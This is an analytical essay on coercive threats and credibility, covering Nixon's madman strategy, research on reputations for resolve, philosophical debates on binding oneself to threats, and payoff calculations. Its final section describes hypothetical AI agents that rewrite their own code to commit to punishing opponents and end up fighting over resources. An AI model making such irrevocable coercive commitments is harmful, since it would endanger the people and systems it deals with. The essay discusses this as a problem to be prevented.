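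The target of a threat knows about it even when voters don't. Nixon worried about how Hanoi and Moscow would interpret his inaction. Kennedy's advisers had similar worries in 1962, and the only time one of them used the word "audience", he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies. A reputation for resolve is what other governments believe about a country's willingness to fight, based on its past conduct. It can suffer even if the country has made no threat because, as Schelling observed, a player who publicly declines an invitation to play chicken has already played.

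Leaders clearly believe in such reputations, but their opponents may not judge them this way. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character and conduct they welcome by its circumstances. An adversary welcomes a retreat, so it is likely to think that circumstances forced the threatener to give way and might not do so next time. On this account, backing down rarely makes a government look weak to its enemies, although standing firm can easily make it look resolute.

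Daryl Press reached the same practical conclusion with a different argument in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argued that leaders judge a threat by the threatener's present power and its interest in the dispute, and pay little attention to what it did last time. In Berlin, one of his cases, Khrushchev let his deadlines pass, yet Western leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. The timing fits Press's argument well, but those leaders might have been even more frightened if Khrushchev had carried out his first threat.

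Snyder and Borghard recount that Haiti's rulers gave in to President Bill Clinton's 1994 threat to invade, even though he had abandoned a mission in Somalia after light casualties. Haitians who opposed the intervention had gathered at the docks and shouted "Mogadishu!" as a reminder of that retreat. Clinton's reputation may have encouraged the rulers to resist at first, but it did not outweigh the force assembled to invade.

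If leaders lose little reputation by backing down, they should also gain little by carrying out a threat. Sechser examined this with data on compellent threats and found that governments gained few reputational benefits from following through. This weakens the case for punishing one target to impress the next. But some punishments reveal more than others. For example, a strong country learns little about whether a government would risk a serious war from watching it easily defeat a weak country.

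Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that the sceptics had looked for the effects of reputation too late. Mercer and Press studied what leaders said and did during crises, but by then a government's reputation may already have affected whether it was challenged. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at which countries got into disputes in the first place, and found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. This is a correlation, and weakness might lead a country both to back down and to attract challengers. They tried to allow for such differences, but no study can measure everything a challenger knows.

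Their explanation would account for much of the earlier evidence. Imagine two countries of equal strength, one known for giving way and the other for standing firm. Rivals challenge the first over ten minor matters, but challenge the second over only the three matters they care about most. They consider each country's reputation before starting a crisis, so a historian reading their papers from the crisis itself may find them discussing only troops and interests. The first country's reputation has still harmed it by bringing seven more challenges.

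Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured whether countries had yielded in earlier disputes, not whether they had dropped a specific threat. A government can yield without having threatened anything, and it can drop an ultimatum without giving up its position, as Nixon did when he cancelled the attack but kept fighting in South Vietnam. In November 1969, Hanoi could see that the threatened attack had not come, which suggested that Nixon's deadlines were unreliable, but also that nearly half a million American troops were still in South Vietnam.

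## Would a leader who seemed mad have been believed

Hanoi may have ignored Nixon's ultimatum partly because he seemed too sane to carry it out. If a wider war would plainly have hurt the United States more than it helped, a calculating president would not start one, and Hanoi's leaders could work that out. The madman strategy tries to defeat this reasoning by making the leader seem incapable of calculating. Nixon tried it in October 1969, when he told Kissinger to describe him to the Soviet ambassador as out of control. Haldeman, his chief of staff, later recalled him predicting that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris "begging for peace" within two days of hearing such a story. (Nixon denied that they ever had this conversation.)

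### How seeming mad could help

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had worked out the idea ten years earlier. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a March 1959 lecture reprinted in 1968, he argued that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener. He thought a threatener could overcome this by binding itself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit that it would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seeming irrational. The forfeit works like *b* in the numerical game. When he gave the lecture, Khrushchev's first Berlin deadline was still running. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reports that he thought each side had to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to fight.

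Another lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", distinguished two ways a leader can seem mad, which the political scientist Roseanne McManus describes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. He can seem unpredictable, as if he might do anything, or he can seem to have abnormal goals. A leader with abnormal goals may be perfectly predictable, but he cares so little about the losses of war, or so much about winning, that fighting looks worthwhile to him.

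Even a little unpredictability can make a threat work if the punishment is terrible. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the numerical game, where the target loses 8 by complying, a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 is far too small to make it comply. But if the target would lose 2,000, it should comply once the chance exceeds 0.4 per cent. Making the punishment a hundred times worse changed nothing when the target was sure that the threatener would back down, but it can change the target's decision when the threatener might be slightly mad.

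Schelling similarly wrote that it is not always an advantage in a conflict to be "inalienably and manifestly rational", and gave the example of mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats of suicide. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how enemies might behave. Neither man was advising an American president to act mad. Drezner writes in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* that neither Ellsberg nor Schelling thought the strategy would work well for long.

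### Why a madman's promises are hard to trust

A madman's threat is easier to believe than his promise to spare a target that complies. If Ellsberg's blackmailer is erratic, he might be 1 per cent likely to punish the target whether or not it complies. Punishment would mean a loss of 2,000, and complying means a certain loss of 8. The target therefore expects to lose 20 by refusing and 28 by complying, so it refuses. It should comply only if that lowers the chance of punishment by more than 0.4 percentage points, and a leader who might attack anyone at any time can't offer that reduction.

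*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. Making a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish a compliant target less credible. Pauly thinks this helps explain why strong states succeed only about a third of the time when they try to coerce others, and he illustrates it with efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

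The dilemma can arise even when nobody is mad. For example, a government that confesses to a secret weapons programme may give the threatener new reasons to punish it or demand more. Targets therefore look for signs that the threatener is sincere and still controls the decision to punish. Pauly thinks targets take bigger risks to avoid a more severe punishment, but always need some assurance. The arithmetic is consistent with his view, since raising the loss from 20 to 2,000 reduced how much safer complying had to make the target, but not to zero.

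One of his remedies is to split up the demands and tie each to a punishment that the threatener can lift separately. For instance, it could lift one set of sanctions when a country admits inspectors and another when the country destroys its weapons. The target would then find out early, and at less risk, whether the threatener keeps its word. Nixon's script for Kissinger gave Moscow much less assurance, because a president who was out of control might not stop once he had got the "little movement" he wanted.

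Powerful countries have more trouble assuring others that they won't punish a country that complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of such promises depends on the threatener's power and its reputation for restraint. A country that can punish whenever it likes has to rely heavily on its reputation, and a leader who seems mad is unlikely to be known for restraint.

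The usual illustration of the madman strategy leaves out this problem. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work* (Talmadge and Seitz, 2025) describes a game of chicken between a large car and a small one. The driver of the large car ought to win, because a crash would hurt her less, but she may swerve if she sees that the other driver is drunk. This explains why acting mad might appeal to the weaker side. But unlike a driver who swerves out of danger, a country that gives in still has to deal with the same opponent the next day.

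### Which kinds of madness might help

McManus uses the assurance problem to distinguish madness that could help a leader from madness that probably won't. She asks whether opponents think the leader weighs consequences in pursuit of extreme goals or doesn't weigh them properly, and whether they expect the madness only in certain situations or all the time.

| How opponents see the leader | Expected effect on coercion | McManus's example |
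|---|---|---|
| Fanatical about one issue | Helpful | Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 |
| Irrational when provoked | Possibly helpful | Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| Fanatical about everything | Harmful | Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion of Iraq |
| Irrational at any time | Harmful | Muammar al-Qaddafi in the 1980s |

Hitler is her only clear example of success. In September 1938 he demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had called him "half mad" and was certain that a refusal would mean war. But Hitler also told Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain at least hoped it was true. Britain and France let him have the territory. Hitler's apparent obsession made the threat believable, and because the obsession seemed to concern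 only Germans living outside Germany, the British could imagine that his demands would end there.

Khrushchev's temper had a mixed effect. In 1956 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called him "essentially emotional" and capable of acting without thinking of the consequences. During the Berlin crisis, British officials worried enough about this to favour recognising East Germany. But Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage the American position, and he was willing to run some risk of war. So a leader who might lash out can frighten a hesitant opponent but have little effect on a determined one.

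Officials under President George W. Bush put little value on Saddam Hussein's promises because they believed he would always want more power. He let weapons inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002, but the United States still invaded the following March. The attacks of September 2001 and the administration's general willingness to intervene abroad also contributed to the invasion. Bill Clinton's officials had dealt with Saddam too and thought they could contain him, which suggests that a leader has limited control over what kind of madman others think he is.

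Ronald Reagan called Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East" and bombed Libya in 1986. One target was a barracks that contained Qaddafi's home. McManus thinks the Americans were more likely trying to kill him than to change his behaviour, as we would expect if they thought no agreement with him would last.

McManus presents these cases as a check on whether her theory is plausible, and they can't show much more than that. Some of the officials may have called an enemy mad because they had already decided to fight him. Nixon is also a difficult case for the theory. In Haldeman's account, the plan was for Hanoi to hear that Nixon was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. Those are the two kinds of madness that McManus thinks might help. But her theory is about leaders whom others believe to be mad, and it doesn't explain how a sane leader could make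 others believe it.

### A test using newspaper reports

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020) reports corrected results from a statistical test of the strategy. McManus's assistants searched English-language newspapers from 1986 to 2010 for leaders described with words such as "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". They ignored leaders' descriptions of themselves and remarks about how a leader sounded (*Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*). McManus then adjusted the counts for how much coverage a typical leader of that country would receive.

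A reputation for madness was bad for deterrence. In about 62,000 observations of pairs of leaders, those with one were more likely to become the target of a new military dispute, and the effect was much larger for strong reputations than for slight ones. Leaders who seem mad may also provoke attacks through their actions, but McManus accounted for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

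Her results for crises are closer to the problem of a refused ultimatum. Once one country had started a dispute, she looked at whether the other responded with military action or threats of its own. Targets were more likely to do so when the leader who had started it had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no clear difference on average. It did seem to help leaders who had less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military strength, like the drunk driver in the small car. McManus suspects that stronger countries do worse because their targets have more reason to fear a later attack. (The correction fixed an error in her measure of relative strength, and this is the part of the study it changed most.)

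McManus's study gives good reason to think that seeming mad invites challenges, but only weak evidence about whether it makes a compellent threat fail. About 2 per cent of the 759 disputes, or roughly 14, began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness. The crisis result disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. It also disappears when she drops disputes in which nobody was trying to change the status quo, which leaves the disputes most like ultimatums.

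### Why leaders rarely gain from acting mad

Talmadge and Seitz reviewed the history in a 2020 article and found that madman tactics typically failed. Sometimes the target missed the signal, as Moscow and Hanoi seem to have missed the secret alert of October 1969. Other targets noticed the signal but didn't believe it, or believed it but doubted that giving in would make them safe.

Disbelief was a particular problem for Nixon, because Soviet officials had known him for years. Drezner quotes one who said that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly". Nixon had reason to expect this disbelief, because he had concluded after visiting Moscow as vice president in July 1959 that Khrushchev's own outbursts were an act.

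A review of this kind can't show how the same leaders would have done with calmer threats. They may have acted mad mainly when they wanted something their opponents were determined not to give up, as Nixon did in Vietnam.

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides which leader seems mad. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz found that seeming mad gave a leader some advantage against foreign adversaries but also did significant political harm at home. That harm could undo the advantage abroad if the adversary expects alarmed ministers or legislators to restrain the leader. Nixon avoided much of this harm by playing the madman in secret, which is harder for a president who makes threats on social media.

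More recent assessments are mostly sceptical. McManus (2025), in a talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, concluded that seeming mad makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. Drezner, writing shortly before Donald Trump's second term began, recalled that Trump had once told his trade negotiator to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". South Korea accepted minor changes to a trade agreement. Drezner thought the act had worked better on allies than on adversaries, and that most foreign leaders now recognised it. In November 2025, Talmadge and Seitz likewise expected little from Trump's abrupt changes in tariffs.

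These assessments came before Trump's 2026 threats against Iran. Iran accepted a ceasefire less than two hours before his April deadline. That could be an exception, although Iran had other reasons to want a ceasefire.

Drezner also worried about what a leader might do if nobody believed the performance, since the only way left to convince anyone would be to carry out an outlandish threat. In 2026 Thomas Reifer warned, in an essay described in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War*, that leaders who deliberately act mad are helping the world drift towards an uncontained war. This is only a prediction, but the danger would exist even if acting mad often worked.

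### Acting mad and being unable to stop

A leader who only pretends to be mad can still choose what to do when the other side refuses. In October 1969 Nixon could get Kissinger to describe him as out of control and still not attack Haiphong harbour. If he really had been unable to stop himself, he would probably have attacked. A leader who is pretending can avoid a war he doesn't want, but he has to hide that he has a choice.

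Each retreat makes it harder for a leader to hide that he is sane, but how much harder depends on the kind of madness he feigns. Suppose a target thinks there is a one in ten chance that a leader is a fanatic who carries out every threat, and that otherwise he is sane and always backs down. If it sees him drop a single threat against another country, it knows that he is sane. Now suppose the possible madman is erratic and carries out only half his threats. The target first puts the chance of punishment at 5 per cent, then lowers it to 2.6 per cent after one retreat and 1.4 per cent after two. If punishment would mean a loss of 2,000, the target complies as long as the chance is at least 0.4 per cent, and the chance falls below that only after the fourth retreat. An unpredictable leader can therefore back down several times and still make a target comply, provided that the punishment is terrible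 enough and that complying would bring safety.

McManus's figures also suggest that retreats may do limited harm. Some of her checks accounted for leaders who had recently threatened or displayed force and then neither used it nor won. She calls all of these cases bluffs, although some were presumably abandoned threats. These leaders were no more likely than others to become targets, and there were weak signs that the other side was less likely to resist when they started a new dispute. However, she was not trying to measure the effect of retreating, and leaders who often back down may choose easier opponents.

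A leader who could not stop would not need to pretend to be mad, but he would go on making demands after his targets had complied. In March 1939, less than six months after Britain and France gave way over the Sudetenland, Hitler occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, and when he invaded it in September they declared war. Chamberlain still believed Hitler's threats but no longer thought that giving in would bring peace.

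## The case for and against binding oneself to a threat

A leader who pretends to be mad has to hide that he can still choose not to carry out his threat. Binding removes that choice, so he has nothing to hide. A government could hand control of the punishment to officers known to want revenge, or to a machine that automatically punishes refusal. The argument for binding is that targets will believe the threat and give in, so the threatener will rarely have to punish anyone. The first argument against it is that some targets will refuse anyway, and the threatener can't then choose to spare them.

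### Schelling on the advantage of having fewer choices

In most decisions an extra option does no harm, because a person can ignore it, but it can hurt someone making a threat. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) credits Schelling with observing that someone trying to deter another may be better off irrational, ignorant of a relevant fact, or with fewer options. The argument about options applies equally to compellence. In the numerical game, the target refuses because it knows that a threatener with a choice will not punish. If the threatener visibly gives up the choice, the target expects punishment for refusing and complies.

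The threatener therefore gains by losing the option to back down. In Kavka's example, a small country that is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal, may keep a larger one from invading. In the game of chicken, a driver can get the same advantage by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

Binding oneself to a threat can deter the other side only if they learn of it while they can still change course. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel needs the other driver to see it in time to swerve. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will answer a nuclear attack automatically, but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers, so the machine deters nobody. If the target has already refused for good, binding only commits the threatener to a punishment that can no longer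 bring compliance.

The punishment itself is still not sensible, since the threatener in the numerical game loses 4 by punishing a target that refuses. Schelling's argument explains why a threatener might want to be unable to stop, but not what it should do if it finds that it can.

### Gauthier's argument for carrying out a failed threat

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to settle that in a 1984 article on deterrence. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument using a nuclear power that wants only to keep the total harm to everyone as small as possible. An enemy will probably attack unless this country really intends to retaliate, but after an attack retaliation would just kill more people. In simplified form, the argument is:

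1. A rational agent does what best serves its aims.
2. Forming a real intention to retaliate best serves this country's aims, because it will probably prevent the attack.
3. It is therefore rational to form the intention.
4. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
5. Retaliating after an attack must therefore be rational.

The conclusion is hard to accept, because retaliation would defeat the only aim the country has. Gauthier defended it by judging an agent's policies instead of its individual acts. An agent that reconsiders at every step could not sincerely threaten to retaliate, so its enemy would attack. If the agent instead chose the best policy and stuck to it, it would probably be safe, and Gauthier held that its acts would be rational because they express that policy.

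MacIntosh points out that this looks like concluding that something is true because it would be useful if it were. Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, objects that the best policy changes after the attack. Gauthier answers that the agent already allowed for the chance of failure when it adopted the policy. MacIntosh replies that the policy could have led to either peace or retaliation before the attack, but can lead only to retaliation afterwards.

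MacIntosh still thinks retaliating can be rational, but for a different reason. He argues that an agent in this position should make itself prefer retaliation, and that it will then be acting on its own preferences if it retaliates. David Lewis considered a similar idea in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He thought an agent that implanted such a desire in itself would be rational only in a minimal sense, because retaliating would satisfy that one desire but conflict with the rest.

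Lewis rejected Gauthier's inference altogether. He saw forming an intention and later retaliating as two separate acts, and found no inconsistency in approving of the first and condemning the second. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour also objected, arguing that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if earlier commitments ensure that the threatener will carry out the threat. That would bring the argument back to Schelling's kind of binding, in which the threatener doesn't need to be persuaded to punish because it can't do anything else.

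Ten years later Gauthier changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) compares two dealings between neighbouring farmers. In the first, a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. Returning the help is a nuisance, but he is still better off than if he had never given the assurance. In the second, a neighbour plans to stop sharing the upkeep of a lane they both use, and the farmer threatens to let it fall apart. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had said nothing.

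A threatener who is refused therefore learns that making the threat was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed at the time. Gauthier concluded that someone who still carries out the threat is ignoring this knowledge. In the numerical game, a threatener that punishes gets −4, when it could have had 0 by never making the threat.

He allowed an exception for general policies. If a firm always retaliates when competitors cut their prices, a particular act of retaliation can be rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been with no such policy. With the numbers from the game, a threatener whose first nine threats succeed and whose tenth fails has gained 90 and loses 4 by punishing. The exception would also help the chain store that threatens a price war in every town. It could rationally fight even in the last town if the whole policy had been profitable, so its rivals could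 not assume that it would give in there and reason backwards to the earlier towns.

The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, whose failure would bring the threatener a disaster that outweighed everything the policy had gained. A rational agent could foresee that it would have no reason to carry out such a threat, and so could not sincerely make it. This is a large concession, because Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence.

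### Kavka on intending to do wrong

Gregory Kavka, who was more concerned with morality than with self-interest, described a "special deterrent situation" in which a defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust act only by intending to harm innocent people in return. The intention would very likely work, and the threatened harm is no greater, or not much greater, than the harm it would prevent. But if the threat failed, carrying it out would clearly be wrong. His example is a nuclear power that would kill millions of civilians to avenge an attack that had already destroyed it.

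Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions from this situation. One is that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the common belief that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. If a man intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult, we think him nearly as bad as a murderer even if the neighbour never insults him again. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because the person who forms it hopes never to act on it, and because it does good merely by influencing someone else.

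He also concludes that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention. Such a person would see that the reasons against retaliating were conclusive, and promising himself to retaliate would not change that. A vengeful person could form the intention easily. So in some situations, being good prevents someone from doing the right thing.

The last conclusion is that a good person might be right to corrupt himself, for instance by entering a re-education programme that would make him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this with handing the punishment to vengeful people or to a machine, except that the defender hands it to his own future self. Conversely, a defender who is already corrupt enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming, because the threat would then stop working.

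These arguments support binding only in narrow circumstances. Kavka thought bluffing would usually be a promising alternative, so special deterrent situations would be rare in practice. Lewis said the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised.

Most ultimatums are even further from Kavka's case. In 1969 Nixon wanted North Vietnam to accept a compromise. He could have said that ending the war would save lives, but Hanoi's refusal was not the kind of atrocity Kavka had in mind. Kavka also assumed that the threat would very likely succeed, but Kissinger's most hopeful estimate that August was a one in three or four chance of success.

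### Parfit's island

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to carry out threats, but he denies that it must then be rational to carry them out.

He imagines two people on a desert island who cannot hide their intentions from each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other her slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who refuses every demand whatever the consequences. Then, in a lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless she gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die.

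Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to die rather than give up a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat even if doing so meant death. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make their lives go worse. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the threat-ignorer's life and had been worth having overall. He also added a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so that giving up the coconut would no longer lead to slavery. Refusing to give it up still seems irrational, because having benefited from the disposition in the past is no reason to die now.

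The same objection seems to apply to Gauthier's exception for policies, although Parfit finished his reply in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's latest work into account. A firm has an ordinary reason to retaliate if it expects enough future benefit from doing so, but if it can justify retaliating only by the policy's past benefits, it is like the threat-ignorer whose disposition once saved his life.

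Another of Parfit's cases comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the father opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that this is rational just because a useful drug caused it.

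Gauthier also argued that people who thought retaliation irrational could not intend it, so they would be safer if they believed his theory. Parfit answers that this would not make the theory true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would benefit them but would still be false.

Parfit's reply is compatible with Schelling's argument, since a threatener may have good reason to bind itself. The dispute with Gauthier matters most when a threatener has resolved to punish but can still stop. In 1984 Gauthier thought it should go ahead because the policy had depended on its willingness to punish, while Parfit thinks it should stop. If a machine controls the punishment, the answer makes no difference to the target, and the threatener needs to decide before making the threat whether binding itself is worthwhile.

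### What the threatener gains and the target loses

The numerical game can help with that decision. Suppose a bound threatener's target complies with probability *p*. The threatener gains 10 when the target complies and loses 4 when it refuses, so the threatener's average payoff is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*). The target loses 20 when it refuses, so its average loss from punishment is 20(1 − *p*).

An unbound threatener will usually get less compliance. Suppose it loses 1 by backing down, and only 30 per cent of targets comply because the rest guess that it won't punish them. It gets 2.3 on average and punishes no one. The table compares this with several kinds of binding. In the last row, the punishment is an atrocity a thousand times worse for the target, but the threatener still loses only 4 by carrying it out.

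| Threatener | Targets that comply | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound | 30% | 2.3 | 0 |
| Bound | 90% | 8.6 | 2 |
| Bound | 50% | 3.0 | 10 |
| Bound | 40% | 1.6 | 12 |
| Bound to an atrocity | 99% | 9.86 | 200 |

With 90 per cent compliance, binding raises the threatener's average gain from 2.3 to 8.6. It also means that in a hundred ultimatums the threatener punishes ten targets, all of which would have escaped punishment if it had been free to back down. (Targets lose 8 by complying too, and far more of them comply.)

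A bound threatener does better than an unbound one once more than 45 per cent of targets comply, which is far below 90 per cent. At 50 per cent compliance, the threatener gains only 0.7 by binding itself, while the average target loses 10 through punishments that would have been avoided if the threatener had backed down.

Threatening an atrocity makes this much worse. The threatener does better than in any other row, because almost everyone complies and the rare punishments barely reduce its payoff. But the target's average loss is a hundred times what it was with the ordinary punishment and 90 per cent compliance. To bring that loss back down to 2, 9,999 targets in 10,000 would have to comply. A threatener that cared about the target's suffering even 4 per cent as much as its own payoff would do better to stay unbound.

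If the threatener also lost 1,000 by committing the atrocity, perhaps because other countries retaliated, binding would beat the unbound threat only if the target complied more than 99.2 per cent of the time. Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats likewise restrains a threatener that would share in the disaster, but not one that could destroy its target with little loss to itself.

Binding looks better when it prevents an atrocity, as in Kavka's example. Suppose the target is about to inflict a harm of 20,000 on innocent people, and the threatened punishment is equally bad. If an unbound threat stops 30 per cent of such targets, the average harm is 14,000. If binding stops 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent of cases involve both the crime and the punishment, and the average harm is 400. But a target that refuses an ordinary ultimatum usually just goes on as before, so the punishment may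 do far more harm than the refusal.

The threatener may also be wrong about *p*. If it binds itself expecting 90 per cent compliance and gets 40 per cent, it ends up with less than the unbound threatener and punishes six targets in ten. An unbound threatener can correct its mistakes, as the Reagan administration did over Nicaragua. If the administration had bound itself to act on the first reports of Soviet fighters, it might have attacked over aircraft that never arrived.

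Schelling's reasoning also doesn't require complete binding. He imagined two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where they might both fall by accident. In the game, the target should comply once the chance of punishment exceeds 40 per cent, so the threatener could bind itself to a 50 per cent chance of punishing refusal instead of a certainty. If 90 per cent of targets still complied, the targets' average loss from punishment would fall from 2 to 1.

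A 0.1 per cent chance of the atrocity should be enough. If compliance stayed at 99 per cent, this would cut the average loss from 200 to 0.2. But a target that ignores certain ruin may also ignore a small risk of it, and a threatener would struggle to create a risk of exactly the right size and convince anyone that it was real.

### Why a target might refuse a bound threatener

In the original game, a target always complies if it knows the threatener can't back down. Real targets may refuse for reasons the game leaves out, and some of those reasons would remain no matter how firmly the threatener bound itself.

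The target may not believe that the threatener is bound, because a bluffer can also claim to be. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that the train had left the station when Nixon could still cancel the attack. Putting a machine in charge might be more convincing, because it would reconsider only if someone had programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public respond to automated nuclear threats. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. Each respondent randomly received an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system, an explicit threat without automation, or an ambiguous threat. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made an explicit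 threat more believable or made respondents more willing to give in, but the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

The experiment modestly supports Schelling's view that a threatener can gain credibility by giving up control. But the Russian threat was meant to deter NATO from acting, and automation might add less credibility to an ultimatum. Respondents also learned about the automation from the scenario, whereas a real government would have to find out whether its rival had built such a system, switched it on and lost the ability to switch it off.

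The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system shows how hard it could be to bind oneself to a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. Soviet leaders could leave the system off, and the official could presumably refuse to launch. A rival that knew this would still have had some reason to doubt that retaliation was certain.

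Other targets believe the threat but cannot comply. A government may not control the forces it has to withdraw, or its leaders may need longer than the deadline allows to agree on an answer. Making the threat more credible doesn't help in these cases. A bound threatener would punish the target for being slow, while one that is free to choose can at least extend the deadline, as Trump said he was doing in April 2026 to give Iran's divided leaders time to agree on a proposal.

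Misunderstandings can have the same result. In August 1969 Xuan Thuy asked Kissinger whether the two sides really had to settle everything by 1 November. A target may also think it has done enough when it hasn't met the threatener's standard, or the one built into the threatener's machine. Even a target that understands the demand may doubt that complying will spare it, because a threatener can bind itself to punish refusal without promising to leave a compliant target alone.

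Finally, the target may have committed itself never to yield. Gauthier suggested that resisting threats might be the rational response to people who make them, in which case threats might be pointless among fully rational people. Such a commitment deters the threat if the threatener learns of it in time. In the numerical game, the threatener would then expect to lose 4 by making a binding threat and nothing by making no threat, so it would not threaten. If the threatener visibly binds itself first, a target that is still free to choose does better to comply. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, a problem that can also arise between artificial agents. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the threatener loses 4 and the target loses 20, like the two people on Parfit's island.

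A few stubborn targets would not discourage a threatener that couldn't tell them from the others. If one target in ten never yields and the other nine always comply, a bound threatener averages 8.6 and punishes only the targets that had committed themselves to resist. It would lose by making such threats only if more than five targets in seven were this stubborn.

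## Artificial agents whose threats are refused

A government that wants to bind itself to a threat usually has to rely on people, who may refuse to carry it out. Some researchers think artificial agents could bind themselves more firmly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, thinks threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of such suffering. Its 2020 research agenda, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about finding ways to keep such systems out of conflict, and has sections on credibility and peaceful bargaining.

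### Why an artificial agent might be unable to back down

If a target can read the program that decides whether to punish, it doesn't have to guess whether the threatener is bluffing. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. These programs can make conditional commitments, such as "punish a refusal, unless the target's program would refuse every threat". Governments make conditional promises too, but others can't inspect their leaders' minds to check whether they will keep them.

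An owner can also delegate the threat by giving an agent a fixed instruction to punish refusal and then cutting off contact. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) suggests that an artificial agent could make devastating commitments much more easily because it could alter its code.

Today's language models don't fit this description well. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers whether a model would carry out a threat. Even with a simpler program, the target would have to know that the code it read was the code in use and that the owner could no longer change it.

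### Two agents that both commit first

Kokotajlo argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat it believes, unless doing so would invite too many more threats. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore control much of what the other does, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully.

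Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullying but disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose, for example, that they must one day divide 100 units of a resource. Agent A can use at most 50 units, while agent B can use all 100. If they fight, each loses 40.

Two well-known rules for fair division give different answers here. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 33 and B gets 67.

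1. Before learning anything about B, A works out that an opponent would rather accept the Nash division than fight. It rewrites its code so that it will attack anyone who offers it less.
2. B knows nothing about A and reasons in the same way, but it thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky division is fair. It rewrites its code to attack anyone who offers it less than that.
3. The agents meet and read each other's code. A insists on 50 and B on 67, which adds up to 117.
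4. Both can see that giving way would be better than fighting, but neither can give way. They fight, and each loses 40.

A would have been 73 units better off accepting B's division, and B would have been 90 better off accepting A's. Being able to read each other's code didn't help, because they had already committed themselves.

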